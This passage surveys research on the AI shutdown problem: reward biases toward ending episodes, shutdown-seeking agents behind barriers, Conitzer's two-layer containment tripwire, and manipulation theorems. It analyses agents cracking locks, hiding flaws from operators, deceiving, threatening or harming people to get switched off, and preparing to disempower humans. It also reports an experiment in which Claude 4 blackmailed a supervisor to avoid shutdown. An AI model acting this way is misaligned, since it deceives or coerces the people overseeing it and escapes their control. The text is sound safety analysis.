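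AIXI may nevertheless go on believing that actions it has never tried are deadly. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either take a safe action or jump off a cliff. It always takes the safe action, which has the same result whether or not jumping is deadly, so it never gets evidence that jumping is harmless. The agent expects to live forever, but it does not conclude that no action could kill it.

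A design that deters bad behaviour with the threat of shutdown depends on the agent believing that breaking a rule would get it switched off. An agent with positive rewards can keep this belief as long as it never breaks the rule. If it breaks the rule once and isn't switched off, the belief weakens, and each further breach that the operator misses weakens it more.

An agent with negative rewards treats surviving an action as a failed attempt to end its existence. Martin and colleagues do not analyse an agent that needs an operator to switch it off, but it would learn in the same way. If it asks for shutdown and the operator ignores it, it becomes less confident that asking works. Its estimates of how well untried actions would work can stay as high as before, and some of those actions may be much more harmful than asking. An operator who ignores modest requests may therefore teach the agent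 to try something else.

### Agents that end episodes early or drag them out

The same effect occurs in ordinary reinforcement learning, where training usually consists of episodes that end when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found it in imitation learning in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*. In the methods they studied, a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that the classifier labels as the expert's. Many implementations give zero reward for everything after an episode ends, without anyone having chosen that value.

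One common reward formula is never negative, so the agent gains by prolonging the episode. In a three-state example, the expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent that returns to the first state once before finishing earns about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly. Given 600 human demonstrations, a simulated robot arm trained with this formula completely failed to learn to reach for or push blocks.

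The same bias can be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper without demonstrations, using a classifier that had learned nothing and gave the same output for every action. The hopper therefore received the same positive reward at each step. It still reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright kept the episode going.

Negative rewards give agents a reason to end an episode early. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes a simulated pendulum whose controller drove it out of bounds to stop ongoing penalties, a false optimum created by combining those penalties with early termination. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025), simulated drivers receive rewards from a learned classifier that spots artificial driving. As the classifier improves, the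 rewards become more negative, and the drivers have less reason to avoid collisions, which end the episode. The paper addresses this with an offset that keeps the average reward at a chosen level.

Engineers also use the bias on purpose. For legged robots, *SoloParkour* (2024) adds a survival bonus of 0.5 per step and replaces any negative total with zero. This gives the robot an incentive to avoid breaking constraints, which can cut off future rewards. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite shift, subtracting the maximum reward so that a robot arm does not delay finishing its job. Both choices assume that the engineer knows whether an ending is good or bad, but an operator may press an off switch after a failure, after a success, or for reasons unrelated to the agent.

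When a reward function is learned from people's preferences, the data may not determine whether it biases the agent toward or against ending an episode. In the usual method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. If the stretches are the same length, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally, so the comparisons cannot determine the constant. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests addressing this by modelling endless zero-reward steps after termination, which give the learned rewards a fixed point of comparison.

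Kostrikov and colleagues instead let the classifier learn a reward for the absorbing state. If this reward is r, ending the episode adds γr/(1 − γ) to the reward for the last action. This is the test above, except that off starts one step later. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks. But *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) objects that an agent may be able to end an episode in several ways, only some of which complete the task. If most of the expected reward comes from reaching the absorbing state, the agent may not learn to distinguish these endings. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends avoiding the problem by comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length. That works for a benchmark, but a machine with an off switch cannot have a fixed running time, because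 the switch is there to stop it early.

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, tested the case closest to shutdown, in which a supervisor can trigger an emergency stop. They took a policy with some ability to land a simulated spacecraft and continued its training with no reward or penalty for being stopped. This should have left the policy unchanged, but the learning rule treated each stop as the end of all future value, so the policy learned to avoid stops and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

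Pronovost and colleagues treat the stop as a truncation, which means the episode ends but the learner counts the estimated value of the next state as if the run had continued. In the opening example, the assistant was neutral only when the off-state reward equaled the reward for working. Truncation applies the same idea to each state separately, as far as the learner's estimates are accurate. The researchers then subtract 1 for every stop because they want the policy to avoid whatever made the supervisor intervene, so their full method still gives the agent a reason to avoid being stopped.

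## Agents whose only final goal is to be shut down

An agent that scores best when it is off will switch itself off as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, because it shuts down instead of doing its tasks. Goldstein and Robinson think people can still get useful work out of an agent whose only final goal is shutdown if a barrier keeps it from shutting down at once. They call this barrier an "unfriendly environment". The agent should be able to get past it once the agent has done enough useful work or gained an ability that its designers consider dangerous.

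Giving an agent shutdown as its only final goal has been called "beneficial goal misalignment". Many safety proposals try to give an AI the same goals as people, but those goals are hard to state and hard to achieve. Shutdown is of no use to people in itself, but a designer can define it fairly simply, for example as the agent using less than a certain amount of computing power, and an agent can achieve it without gathering money or power. The same goal works for any job. Someone who finds a safe way to tell an AI to make paperclips has learned little about how to tell one to manage a business, but a shutdown-seeking agent could do either job as long as its operator makes shutdown depend on doing it.

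The operator still has to judge whether the agent has done the job. Goldstein and Robinson mention a simulated robot whose programmers wanted it to pick up a ball. It learned to hover its hand in front of the ball so that people thought it had grasped it. An agent that is shut down for satisfying an operator would likewise benefit from work that only looks finished. The job is therefore still hard to specify, but the difficulty now lies in the operator's test for lifting the barrier. A mistake may do less harm, because an agent that has fooled its operator into shutting it down can do nothing more, although a faulty bridge design can still cause harm after the agent that drew it is off.

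### The locked safe

In Goldstein and Robinson's main example, designers worry that an AI will learn to hack. They lock its shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open by cracking a code, and they offer to open the safe in return for completed tasks. At each step, the AI can work on the tasks or try to crack the code.

A weak agent has almost no chance of cracking the safe that holds its shutdown button, so its quickest way to the button is to do the tasks. The operator checks the work and opens the safe, and the agent presses the button. A capable agent cracks the code and presses the button without doing any work. But it has used its hacking ability only on the safe, and the operator learns that it can hack when they find it shut down.

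To illustrate where an agent switches between working and attacking the lock, suppose being off is worth 1, the discount factor is again 0.9, and the tasks take five steps. Working is then worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If each attack on the lock succeeds with probability p, the value V of attacking until it opens satisfies V = 0.9 × (p + (1 − p)V), which gives V = 0.9p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

| Chance of cracking the code per step | Value of attacking the lock | Value of working for five steps | Agent's choice |
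|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.59 | work |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.59 | work |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.59 | attack |

The agent switches from working to attacking the lock when p reaches about 16%. If the tasks take twenty steps instead of five, it switches at about 1.5%, because working is now a much slower way to reach the button. The ability level at which the agent switches therefore depends on the length of the job as well as on the lock. If a designer assigns longer jobs without strengthening the safe, less capable agents will also attack the lock instead of working. The calculation also assumes that the agent prefers to be shut down sooner. An agent that cares only about being off eventually has no reason to prefer five steps of work to a thousand attacks on the lock. The table also leaves out the option of deceiving or provoking the operator into opening the safe early.

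Goldstein and Robinson give three other examples:

- Designers who worry about internet access store the instructions for shutting down on a website, so the agent can follow them only once it can get online.
- Designers who want to contain a robot lock it in a room and put the shutdown button in the room next door.
- Designers who worry about disobedience give the agent a shutdown goal and order it not to shut down, so it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

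A barrier that responds only to a dangerous ability gives the agent no reason to do useful work, so the operators must also offer shutdown in return for that work, as they do with the safe.

These barriers might encourage the agent to acquire the abilities its designers fear. In the numerical example, a weak agent would do slightly better to practise than to work if three steps of practice could raise its chance of cracking the code from 1% to 50%. Goldstein and Robinson reply that dangerous abilities are useful for most goals, so they doubt that other AIs would be less motivated to seek them. They add that a shutdown-seeking agent would use these abilities only to shut down. The second reply matters more, because the designers have made hacking the direct way to this agent's only goal, whereas it may help an ordinary agent with only some of its tasks. The extra motive is harmless only if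 the agent goes straight to the button once it can.

### Entrenchment before the first attempt

An agent can pursue a harmless goal to a harmful extreme. Suppose an AI's goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips. After making them, it still isn't completely certain it has succeeded, so it makes more. Even with a million paperclips and 99.999% confidence, it can gain a little by checking again. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and warn that the AI could keep using up resources until it competes with humanity for them. They derive entrenchment from three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, it gives every possible event a probability above zero, and it gets utility only from meeting its goal.

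Changing the goal to exactly a thousand paperclips removes the reason to make extra ones, but the agent may still count them over and over. A deadline may help more, although an agent unsure of the date could carry on past it.

According to Goldstein and Robinson, the goal of shutting down differs from the goal of making paperclips in two ways. An agent that has shut down can do nothing more to secure its goal. It also cannot wrongly believe that it has shut down, because, as Descartes argued, a thinking being can be certain that it exists. Anything the agent does to secure its goal must therefore come before it first succeeds in shutting down.

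They concede in a note that such an agent might have a reason to disempower humanity first. It could worry that its attempt to get shut down will fail and that people will then prevent it from ever trying again. They reply that people may stop an agent that tries to disempower them, so it would do better to make a reasonable attempt at shutdown right away.

Whether that reply works depends on the agent's discount factor and its chances of success. Suppose a quick attempt takes one step and succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent gets no second chance if it fails. The agent could instead spend two steps first making sure that nobody can interfere, which raises its chance of success to 99.9%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the quick attempt is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86, compared with 0.9³ × 0.999 = 0.73 for preparing first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quick attempt is worth 0.94 and preparing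 first is worth 0.97, so the more patient agent prepares. It would choose the quick attempt only if the risk of people stopping it during its preparations were above about 3%. Goldstein and Robinson's reply therefore gets weaker as the agent becomes harder to stop, and is weakest for an agent that could actually disempower people.

A more reliable button gives more protection. In the same example, if a quick attempt works more than 98% of the time, even the patient agent tries it immediately, however safely it could prepare. The agent also has no reason to prepare if it can try again after a failure. But an agent that doesn't discount at all has reason to repair any flaw in the button that it can before pressing it, however long that takes.

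Goldstein and Robinson add that if people notice such an attempt to disempower them, they can let the agent shut down immediately instead of trying to block the attempt. This would end the danger from that agent. But if the agent expects this response, threatening people becomes a way to get shut down.

The argument that a switched-off agent cannot entrench anything also has a gap, because it covers only what the agent does itself. Conitzer warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) that an agent might first release other powerful AI systems into the world to make sure that its own shutdown succeeds. Those systems could keep checking and defending the result after the agent is off.

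### Other agents and changes to the goal

A shutdown-seeking agent may also create subordinate agents, which could be dangerous if they don't seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson imagine telling an agent that its operators will shut it down once it has made enough paperclips. The agent might then create subordinates that specialise in parts of the process. Goldstein and Robinson point out that utility indifference has the same problem.

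Goldstein and Robinson do not think the problem is serious. An agent that builds another faces much the same risks as a human designer, since the new agent may learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one in an undesirable way. It therefore has a reason to make the new agent safe. Because a shutdown goal suits any task, they think a shutdown-seeking agent might give its subordinates shutdown goals too.

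But unlike a human designer, who has to live with whatever the new AI does later, a shutdown-seeking agent cares only about its own shutdown. It needs its subordinates to behave until the operator presses the button, and has no stake in what they do afterwards. So it might control a dangerous helper with temporary restrictions instead of giving it a safe goal, and those restrictions could lapse once the agent is off. An operator could respond by refusing to shut the agent down until all its subordinates are off. The agent would then have a reason to shut its helpers down, but also a reason to hide any it couldn't shut down.

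The shutdown goal can also make an agent harder to correct. If operators try to remove the goal, the agent may resist, because it is less likely to be shut down without it. Soares and colleagues want agents to be corrigible, which means letting people change the agents' goals. Goldstein and Robinson accept that shutdown-seeking agents may resist such changes, and present shutdown-seeking as a route to safety that does not require corrigibility.

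Operators could often avoid this conflict by switching the agent off before they change it. The agent has no reason to object as long as being off satisfies its goal whatever happens later. Changes made while the agent is running would be more difficult. An operator who discovers a weak lock on the safe will want to replace it, but a stronger lock would delay the agent's shutdown, so the agent loses by this change just as it does by having its goal removed. It therefore has a reason to hide the weakness until it can use it.

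### From negative rewards to a tripwire

A tripwire is a mechanism that stops a system when it gains a specified capability or takes a specified action. Usually, someone has to define the condition and watch for it. Martin and colleagues doubted in 2016 that any such condition would be secure against a sufficiently intelligent agent, and suggested a tripwire that works without anyone specifying, checking or enforcing a condition. An agent whose rewards are all negative has a reason to destroy itself once it is competent enough, instead of improving itself further.

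They admitted that an agent that seeks its own death is itself a safety risk, and wrote that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. Without such a way, the easiest method the agent finds could also harm people. Destroying itself might also take far more competence than doing serious damage, in which case the tripwire would trigger too late.

Goldstein and Robinson give the agent a button as its safe method of shutting down. They also make the tripwire respond to particular abilities, such as hacking or getting online, whereas Martin and colleagues relied on general competence. This brings back a kind of condition, since designers must decide what each barrier tests and how hard it should be to get past. But they no longer have to watch for the ability, because the agent reveals it by shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson think this may be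 the approach's biggest advantage for AIs already released.

They name two dangers that giving an AI a shutdown goal does little to address. An AI that lacks the goal may pretend to be safe during tests so that people release it, which the literature calls a treacherous turn. An AI that starts with the goal may also lose it, as people sometimes change what they want. In either case, an operator who relied on the tripwire would see the AI still working and wrongly conclude that it had no dangerous abilities.

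Conitzer compares the mechanism to a safety valve, which opens when the pressure reaches a set level. Such a valve seems impossible for general capability, because a system capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable enough to prevent its own shutdown. He gets around this by giving the system a reason to open the valve itself. He describes the result as a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed, which combines limiting the AI's capabilities with controlling its goals.

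### Two layers of containment

Conitzer's design puts an AI inside two layers of containment, with the shutdown button between them. The outer layer is as strong as its builders can make it, and the inner one is deliberately weaker. An AI that escapes the inner layer can therefore press the button without escaping the outer one. The button should be simple, fast and reliable. People use the AI through a restricted channel, such as text messages.

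The design depends on the order in which a series of increasingly capable AIs gains abilities:

| What the AI can do | Intended result |
|---|---|
| Useful work, but not escape from the inner layer | It works for people |
| Escape from the inner layer, but nothing dangerous | It presses the button at once |
| Escape from the outer layer, manipulate people or release other AIs | Nobody builds it, because a weaker AI has already shut down and given warning |

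Each dangerous ability needs its own way out of the inner layer, one that is easier than using the ability dangerously. For instance, designers who fear unrestricted access to the web could set up a public website and tell the AI that a single visit will shut it down. Visiting that site would be among the easiest things an AI with unrestricted access could do. To detect an AI that understands people well enough to manipulate them, Conitzer suggests puzzles about what people think and want, since solving these should be easier than manipulating someone.

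The text channel weakens the outer layer, because an AI could use it to persuade a person to change the computer system that contains the AI. But an AI with no channel would be useless. Conitzer considers sealing the AI in completely and reading its work only after it is off. He finds that this may not be safe either, because the AI might have written the work to trick people into running it again outside the container.

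Goldstein and Robinson want doing the work to be the agent's easiest way to shutdown, and they want getting past the barrier without doing it to take a large leap in ability, but Conitzer wants the inner layer to be no stronger than safety allows. A barrier that demands a large leap gets more work out of the agent, but it also lets the agent's abilities come closer to a dangerous level before it breaks through and shuts down. Both aims can be met only if there is a wide gap between the abilities a job needs and those that would be dangerous. Such a gap is plausible for an AI that designs leaflets, but much less so for one that looks for security flaws, because that job requires hacking.

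Conitzer describes two ways to get work from the AI. One is Goldstein and Robinson's promise to shut it down in return for good work. The other is to give it a secondary goal of being helpful, which it pursues if it fails to get itself shut down. With a secondary goal, the AI does not have to trust its operators' promise. Designers can also use whatever other safety methods they have to choose that goal, and add the shutdown goal as a failsafe. But an AI that puts the secondary goal above a quick shutdown may delay pressing the button. For example, Conitzer writes that an AI previously trained to complete every objective might put off its shutdown until it had finished the secondary task, perhaps after making major changes in the world.

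### The informal theorem

Conitzer states what must be true for his design to prevent dangerous AI altogether. He describes an AI by a capabilities vector, a list of numbers that measure its abilities. For example, suppose the first number measures hacking and the second persuasion, and an AI at c = (8, 6) would be dangerous. One vector is lower than another here if both of its numbers are lower.

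He assumes that for every dangerous vector c, there is a lower vector a, such as (4, 3), for which four things hold:

- (a) Any AI at a or above can break out of the inner layer.
- (b) Before anyone tries an AI at c, people try one at some vector b between a and c, such as (6, 5), and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
- (c) The AI at b immediately breaks out of the inner layer and presses the button.
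- (d) People then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

His informal theorem is that under these assumptions nobody ever creates an AI with dangerous capabilities. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody creates an AI at c. By (b), people had already evaluated an AI at b. By (a), that AI was able to break out of the inner layer, and by (c) it did so and pressed the button. By (d), people then stopped creating stronger AI. But c is stronger than b, so nobody created an AI at c, which contradicts the supposition.

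The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, each of which prevents a different failure. Conitzer calls the assumptions rather strong and says his purpose is to show how hard it is to make the design foolproof.

Without (a), an AI can become dangerous in a way nobody anticipated. Suppose the designers make it possible to reach the shutdown button by hacking but not by persuasion. An AI at (2, 9) could then manipulate people but not reach the button. The weaker AIs before it would not have shut down either, so the operators would have had no warning.

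Without (b), abilities can jump. If one AI is at (3, 2) and the next is at (8, 6), nobody has tested an AI in between, and the new one is dangerous. It may still press the button immediately, since it can get out of the inner layer and has a shutdown goal. But the theorem no longer applies, so people have to rely on the AI doing what its designers intended. The same thing can happen without a jump if a developer runs a stronger model before finishing its evaluation of the last one.

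Without (c), the AI at b can escape from the inner layer but doesn't, or doesn't immediately. It may not have learned the goal its designers intended. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets some reward for steps towards shutdown and comes to value the steps themselves, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Conitzer adds that an AI might start to care about its own survival, or wonder whether it is in a simulation. In all these cases, people see an AI that keeps working, take it to be less capable than it is, and build the one at c.

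An AI with exactly the intended goal might also delay if it follows evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how likely a good outcome is given that the agent takes it, even if the action does not cause the outcome. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Suppose an AI is about to press its shutdown button, but could first help similar AIs elsewhere to shut down. Its chance of being shut down is 95% without their help and 99% with it, and stopping to help them lowers that chance by one percentage point. It believes that similar AIs make the same choice as it does 90% of the time. Given that it helps, its chance of shutdown is 95 + 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 97.6%, and given that it doesn't, 95 + 0.1 × 4 = 95.4%. An AI that follows evidential decision theory therefore helps first. One that follows causal decision theory presses the button immediately, because its choice has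 no effect on what the others do.

According to Conitzer, functional decision theory, another rival to causal decision theory, may also recommend helping. He suggests giving an agent the goal of shutting down without help from other AIs, which might remove this reason to delay. He admits that such worries may seem fanciful for today's systems, but the design is meant to stop AIs that can reason at a human level or beyond, and he thinks people are likely to misjudge how sophisticated that reasoning is.

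If (d) is false, the tripwire works but people carry on regardless. Improving the AI, the button or the containment cannot make (d) true, because (d) is about what people do after the AI has shut down.

Conitzer also considers a weaker claim, that adding a shutdown goal to other safety measures never makes things worse. He thinks nobody can prove this in general, because an unexpectedly powerful AI that stayed on might turn out to be good for people. He could hope for a proof only by assuming that people want an AI to shut down whenever its abilities make them uncomfortable. Even then, the goal could do harm in some cases, because it gives an AI that was otherwise content to stay in its container a reason to break out. If the exits are harder than the designers thought, the AI has that reason but no safe way to act on it. The tripwire may still help even if (a) fails for some abilities, because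 an AI may develop an ability the designers anticipated before one they didn't, and its shutdown would then warn them in time.

### What operators do after a shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson treat an AI shutting itself down before finishing its work as a chance to learn. If it shuts down at once, they argue, its designers were not good enough at building the barrier between the AI and shutdown, and they should be relieved that shutdown was all it aimed at. They can then build a better barrier and try again. Conitzer fears this repetition. He argues that the failsafe was pointless if operators turn the AI back on and only make it harder for the AI to shut itself down.

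Each position makes sense for a different cause of shutdown. If someone left the button within easy reach, the AI has revealed nothing dangerous, and the operators can move the button. If the AI cracked a code that nobody expected it to crack, it has shown a dangerous ability, and a stronger code would only hide that ability. Conitzer accepts that operators might reasonably continue after studying the event and learning something that makes them comfortable. But the people who decide which kind of shutdown occurred also want the AI to work. He imagines an arms race in which developers repeatedly strengthen the inner layer, until the AI can do dangerous things in the world without first getting a chance to shut itself down. Even developers who handle each shutdown carefully may eventually face a dangerous ability that none of them foresaw. Conitzer notes that other safety methods that rely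 on shutting an AI down at a warning sign have the same weakness.

An AI built this way may spend its time looking for ways to shut down instead of working. Conitzer thinks this could well happen if someone just gave one of today's language models such goals, but that designers can make the AI's best plan to try briefly to shut down and then work.

The example of the safe partly supports him. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the lock is unbreakable, and that if it is breakable, each attack has a 50% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the lock is unbreakable. If the tasks take five steps and the discount factor is 0.9, the agent's best plan is to attack twice and, if both attacks fail, start work. If the tasks take fifty steps, it attacks up to ten times before starting work, which is still a modest loss.

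This result depends on the agent weighing a small chance of early shutdown against the delay to its work. An agent that ranks shutdown strictly above its secondary goal doesn't weigh the two, so it has a reason to keep trying to get shut down as long as another attempt has any chance of success. It may never start on the secondary goal. Designers could prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, or by ensuring that repeated attempts don't raise the chance of shutdown.

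Goldstein and Robinson discuss such losses as part of the safety tax, the usefulness that people give up in exchange for safety. They share Thornley's worry that developers will skip a safety method that sacrifices too much usefulness, and add that even a few such developers could create serious risks. To avoid the tax, they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development. Developers would test their methods on these AIs, which they consider unlikely to harm people, and later use the same methods to build AIs with other goals for customers. They concede that the AIs customers use would then have no tripwire. Tests on an AI that goes straight for its off switch would also reveal little about how an AI with a different goal would treat its own.

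Thorstad counts shutdown-seeking among the technical strategies for the shutdown problem. He argues that whether developers should accept a safety tax, the losses that come with a safer design, depends on how much AIs actually resist shutdown. On that view, developers should find out more about ordinary agents before they accept the losses of a shutdown-seeking one. But a tripwire could be useful even if resistance is rare, since it also warns people that an AI has become more capable than they thought.

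A barrier that keeps an AI from shutting itself down for a long time creates a different danger. Conitzer imagines a very powerful AI that helps people with so much that they come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, and then one day finds a way to shut itself down. To make this less likely, he suggests puzzles that an AI either solves right away or never solves, so that years of effort bring it no closer to shutdown. Such puzzles would also reduce wasted effort, because even an AI that puts shutdown first would gain nothing by trying again after an early failure.

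If the AI does shut down, people could go back to a slightly weaker model that had not found a way to do so, unless the sudden loss had already done too much damage. But a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, may have created the way to shut down. Older models could then use it too, and might do so as soon as people turned them on.

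## Whether the agent would manipulate operators into switching it off

A barrier can keep an agent away from its shutdown button, but the operator can still press the button or lift the barrier. An agent that wants to be off can therefore manipulate the operator into doing either. Goldstein and Robinson call this a major challenge for their proposal. They take the objection from Soares and colleagues, who raised it against agents designed to value shutdown too highly.

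### The original objection

The model of Soares and colleagues has three steps. The agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees whether they pressed it and acts again. If they press it and the agent shuts down, the agent gets a fixed utility c. If they don't press it, the agent's utility is determined by its ordinary goals.

Suppose the agent can start with a default action or a manipulative one that raises the chance of a press from p to q. If nobody presses, the default action is worth v and the manipulative one is worth χ less. Their Theorem 2 states that the agent prefers to manipulate once c is high enough. Comparing the two expected utilities shows that this happens when

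c > v + χ(1 − q)/(q − p).

As an illustration, let v = 10, χ = 2 and p = 10%.

| Chance of a press after manipulation | Agent manipulates if shutdown is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17 |
| 50% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 10.25 |
| 100% | 10 |

If a designer set c at 12, an agent that succeeds half the time would not manipulate, but a more persuasive agent would. In this model, manipulating lowers the agent's score only if nobody presses the button, because being off is worth c whatever the agent did beforehand. An agent that is certain to succeed will therefore manipulate for any c above 10, however large χ is.

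Soares and colleagues call this potentially very dangerous, because the manipulation may take the form of deliberate harm.

Soares and colleagues reject adding a penalty for manipulation as a remedy. In their example, an agent hides its real goals from its programmers, and a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. Even if the programmers expect this search to fail, they are running code that looks for ways to harm them. Soares and colleagues compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants its programmers to press the shutdown button.

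### Thornley's theorem

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent has a utility function. He considers a situation in which the agent can do one of three things:

- Prevent, which lowers the chance of a press, say to 2%;
- Leave, which lets the operator decide, with a chance of 10%;
- Cause, which raises the chance, say to 50%.

The only possible results are that someone presses the button and the agent shuts down immediately, or that nobody does and it carries on. The three actions change only the probabilities of these results, so the agent loses nothing by manipulating people.

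The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. If it prefers one outcome to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.
4. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
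5. It looks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it expects to follow.
6. It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

Under the fifth assumption, the agent treats each action as a gamble between a press and no press. The second, fourth and sixth assumptions together let it ignore which action it took and compare only the odds of a press. If it prefers the pressed outcome, then under the third assumption it ranks a 50% chance of a press above 10%, and 10% above 2%, so it chooses Cause. If it prefers the unpressed outcome, the ranking reverses and it chooses Prevent.

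Thornley also assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so even a slight preference determines its choice. If the pressed outcome is worth 1.01 and the unpressed one is worth 1, Cause is worth 1.005 and Leave is worth 1.001, and the agent always chooses Cause.

A shutdown-seeking agent is designed to prefer the outcome in which the shutdown button is pressed, whereas it is debatable whether an ordinary agent would prefer it. The designers of a shutdown-seeking agent can avoid the theorem's conclusion only by changing the situation or making one of the assumptions false. Most of the assumptions describe sensible choice under uncertainty, and an agent that broke the third or the fifth would be of little use. Making manipulation disadvantageous for the agent and making the agent averse to it look more promising.

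Since losses deter patient agents less, Thornley notes that designers who rely on impatience must make sure that manipulation always requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent is willing to make. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, describes causing the button to be pressed as a "perverse variant" of the problem and cites this condition as one still to be met. The condition is harder to meet for an agent whose only final goal is shutdown, because losing energy or money matters to it only if the loss delays shutdown or makes it less likely. Its designers can deter manipulation only by making it a slower or less reliable way to get shut down.

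Thornley doubts that training can give an agent a reliable aversion to manipulation. Trainers might punish an agent for blocking the shutdown button, but the agent could also offer misleading arguments, make promises or threats, recruit other agents or build a decoy button. If trainers punish these too, the agent may learn to avoid only the methods on their list. The aversion might also be too weak. It could hold in training but fail when the agent meets a much better opportunity than any it has seen before. Thornley's examples are ways to prevent the button being pressed, but there are just as many ways to cause a press. In a shutdown-seeking agent, the aversion would also have to outweigh the agent's only final goal.

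### Ways to bring about a press

The theorem treats everything that raises the chance of a press alike, but some of the methods are much worse than others.

| What the agent does | When it works | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the switch itself | It can get past the barrier | The unfinished work |
| Asks openly | The operator agrees | The unfinished work |
| Does poor work | The operator notices and gives up on it | The work, and more if anyone relies on it |
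| Deceives the operator | The operator believes it | Accurate knowledge of the agent, and whatever they stake on the false belief |
| Threatens the operator | The operator takes the threat seriously | A free decision, and more if the agent carries out the threat |
| Causes harm | The damage is bad enough for the operator to press | Whatever the agent damages |

The first three usually make the agent less useful without making it dangerous. An open request is the best of them, because the operator can refuse and learns that the agent is seeking shutdown. It is also safe for the agent to press the switch itself, unless it stops in the middle of something that needs supervision, such as moving heavy machinery.

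Poor work gets the agent switched off only if the operator notices it, so the agent has a reason to fail conspicuously. Such an agent is easier to catch than one that hides its mistakes to stay in use. But a conspicuous failure can still hurt people if the agent runs a power grid or advises doctors.

Deception can do damage that lasts after the agent is off. If an agent gets itself switched off by faking evidence that it has learned to hack, the operator may spend months strengthening the wrong barrier or blame a component that was working properly. If the agent fakes a finished job instead, the operator may use the unfinished work.

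People would have less reason to resist threats from an agent that wants to be switched off than from one that wants to stay on. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Giving in would have meant leaving a blackmailer running. Most people would switch off an agent that threatened them anyway, so an agent that used threats to get switched off would rarely need to carry them out, but it would also have little reason not to make them.

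If the agent turns to causing harm, how much it needs to cause depends on the operator. The agent has no reason to delete a second file if the operator switches it off after the first, but it may move on to something worse if the operator tolerates deleted files. It has no reason to cause more harm than it takes to get switched off, but nothing in its goal keeps that amount small.

### When an agent may cause its own shutdown

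To accommodate agents whose actions would lead to catastrophe, Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests. Because he is concerned with arguments that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, he asks only that an agent obey requests to shut down in such circumstances, not try to prevent those requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

A shutdown-seeking agent could meet all three requirements and still be dangerous. It would obey every request to shut down and never try to prevent one, and wrecking a laboratory to provoke a request would count as pursuing its goal competently. The definition still suits Thorstad's purpose of asking whether people could stop an agent before it caused a catastrophe.

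Designers can limit the ban without dropping it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models shutdown as a game in which a robot can block its shutdown, cause it or defer to another player. When no shutdown is called for, causing one must always be worse for the robot than some other action. This requirement still allows a robot to cause its shutdown in a real emergency. But a robot can also create the emergency, for example by starting a fire, so designers would have to judge whether shutdown was called for by looking at the situation before the robot acted.

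Thorstad also objects to using Thornley's theorem as evidence that AIs would resist being stopped, because the theorem describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when told to because he then prefers to drop it. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running, but prefer to shut down once someone asks it to.

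A request to shut down can change the agent's preference in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on would be a mistake. Suppose an agent gives its plan a 99% chance of being worth 10 and a 1% chance of a disaster worth −500. Carrying on is worth 4.9, which is better than shutting down for 0. If a request raises its estimate of the chance of disaster to 5%, carrying on is worth −15.5 and the agent prefers to be off. Second, carrying on after a request means ignoring it. An agent that cares about people's wishes will mind doing that, even if it may not mind how its button came to be pressed when nobody has asked for anything. On this view, the theorem's sixth assumption fails once someone has made a request.

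This helps with an agent that wants to work until someone asks it to stop. It helps much less with a shutdown-seeking agent, which prefers to be off both before and after the request. Shutdown is also the agent's only final goal, so it has no independent concern for people's wishes. Thorstad thinks showing that AIs will be so indifferent to human preferences would take further argument, but Goldstein and Robinson deliberately give their agent no other final goal.

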